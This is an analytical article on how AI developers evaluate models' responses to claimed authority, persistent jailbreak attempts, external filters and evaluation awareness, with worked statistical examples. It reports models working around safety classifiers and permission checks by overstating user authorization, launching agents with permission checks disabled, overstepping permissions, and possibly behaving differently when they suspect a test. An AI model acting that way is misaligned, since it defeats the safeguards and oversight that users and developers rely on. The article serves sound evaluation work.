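| Claude Mythos Preview | Honesty about false premises | 80.0%, up from 76.0% for Opus 4.6 |

The last two rows concern false claims, not harmful requests.

Anthropic's result on authorization is the closest to the case of the supposed police officer. The newer model, Mythos 5.1, did slightly worse than another recent model, although it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A model can therefore become more willing to take a user's word even as it becomes more reliable in other ways.

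OpenAI's 99.99% figure is weak evidence about claimed professions, because a user who claims to be a police officer may not be trying to override any instruction. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, independent of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI tested the effect of persistent pressure using attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Separate tests simulate long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and measure the share of the model's messages that follow policy. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test.

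The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 20 messages in each conversation and gives out the address in one of those messages. By the second method it would score 95%, even though it discloses the address in every conversation.

In the Sonnet 5 results, sycophancy fell, but responses that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing became slightly more common. This possible side effect resembles the trade-off in the training experiments, where models that learned to resist pressure sometimes rejected valid corrections.

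### Tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI draws some of its hardest tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expects those earlier models to score lower.

This kind of selection can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second fails 5% of the time. The second looks 20 times as safe, though a test built from its own failures would show the reverse.

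Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This guards against a model learning to resist only the attacks it trained on, but it doesn't remove the advantage from selection, because that attacker also targeted earlier models. Prompts written without reference to how any of the compared models respond would give the clearest evidence of progress.

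### Trained refusals and external filters

When a deployed product blocks a request, the model may have declined it, or a separate filter may have stopped it. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that it uses in production. Such results say more about training than tests of the finished product do, because two very different models can give users the same protection:

| | Product A | Product B |
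|---|---|---|
| Model complies with framed harmful requests | 30% | 2% |
| Filter stops the resulting harmful responses | 95% | 25% |
| Harmful responses that reach the user | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Testing only the finished products would show no difference, even though training had worked far better in Product B. The difference would appear once a user raised a topic that the filter doesn't cover. Anthropic's extra safeguards on Fable target high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A shop can't count on such safeguards to detect a home address or agreement with a false delivery date.

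The filter can also change which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered queries on some topics instead of Fable 5. A tester who got a safe answer might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Users may find this as frustrating as over-refusal by the model, so a developer should count these cases too, but retraining the model would not fix them.

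Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds an assistant on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its assistant may not do as well.

Developers also use information from outside the chat to decide how much help a model should give. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through verification programs for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A real researcher can then get help without having to persuade the model. OpenAI has trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra's refusals are still trained behavior, although the flag comes from outside the model.

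Verification doesn't determine how the model responds to unchecked claims. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any tendency to believe users is probably also present in the version open to everyone. The filters limit the consequences in the areas they cover, but elsewhere the public depends on the model's judgment.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a real user. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more than earlier models did. A model that voices the suspicion doesn't necessarily act on it, but its good results are harder to interpret.

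Suppose a model complies with 100 of 10,000 framed requests in a test, and suspects a test in 9,600 of them. In the worst case, all 100 failures came from the other 400 conversations, so the model complied 25% of the time when it didn't suspect a test. If the failures were spread evenly, it complied 1% of the time in both groups. The overall rate is 1% in either case, so developers should report results separately for conversations with and without signs of suspicion.

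Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator examined the model's internal states in each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly they showed awareness of a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

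The 43% figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. For framed requests, behavior could plausibly change in either direction. The shop's assistant might refuse more carefully because it thinks someone is grading it, or give out the address because it assumes the customer is fictional.

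Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Testers could check this by running the same framed requests in two versions of a test, one that looks artificial and one built from real order records with the customers' details replaced. If compliance differed, the realistic version would better predict how the assistant will behave in use.

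### Evidence from real use

Monitoring actual use avoids some of these problems, though it may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties monitors rely on to catch misbehaving systems are weakening. Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with very rare ones in which the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because the model can also make false claims of authority, a system that checks permissions should not rely on the model's account of what the user authorized.

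OpenAI came closer to a controlled comparison by simulating how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and labeling the results for misaligned behavior. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags concerned agents that overstepped their permissions, so the result provides little evidence about how models respond to flattery or claimed authority.

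The same approach could measure how claimed authority affects a model's responses in ordinary chats. A developer would take a random sample of conversations, remove personal details, and find risky requests that came with a claimed profession or permission. The developer would then replay each conversation with and without the claim and compare the responses. Comparing these requests with other risky requests would be misleading, because people who say they are nurses or police officers probably ask for different things.

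The sample of conversations would have to be very large. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a risky request, and one in ten of those included a claim of authority, a million conversations would yield only about 100 cases. The sample should also be random, not drawn from responses that users disliked, because someone who gets a prohibited answer by posing as a police officer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.
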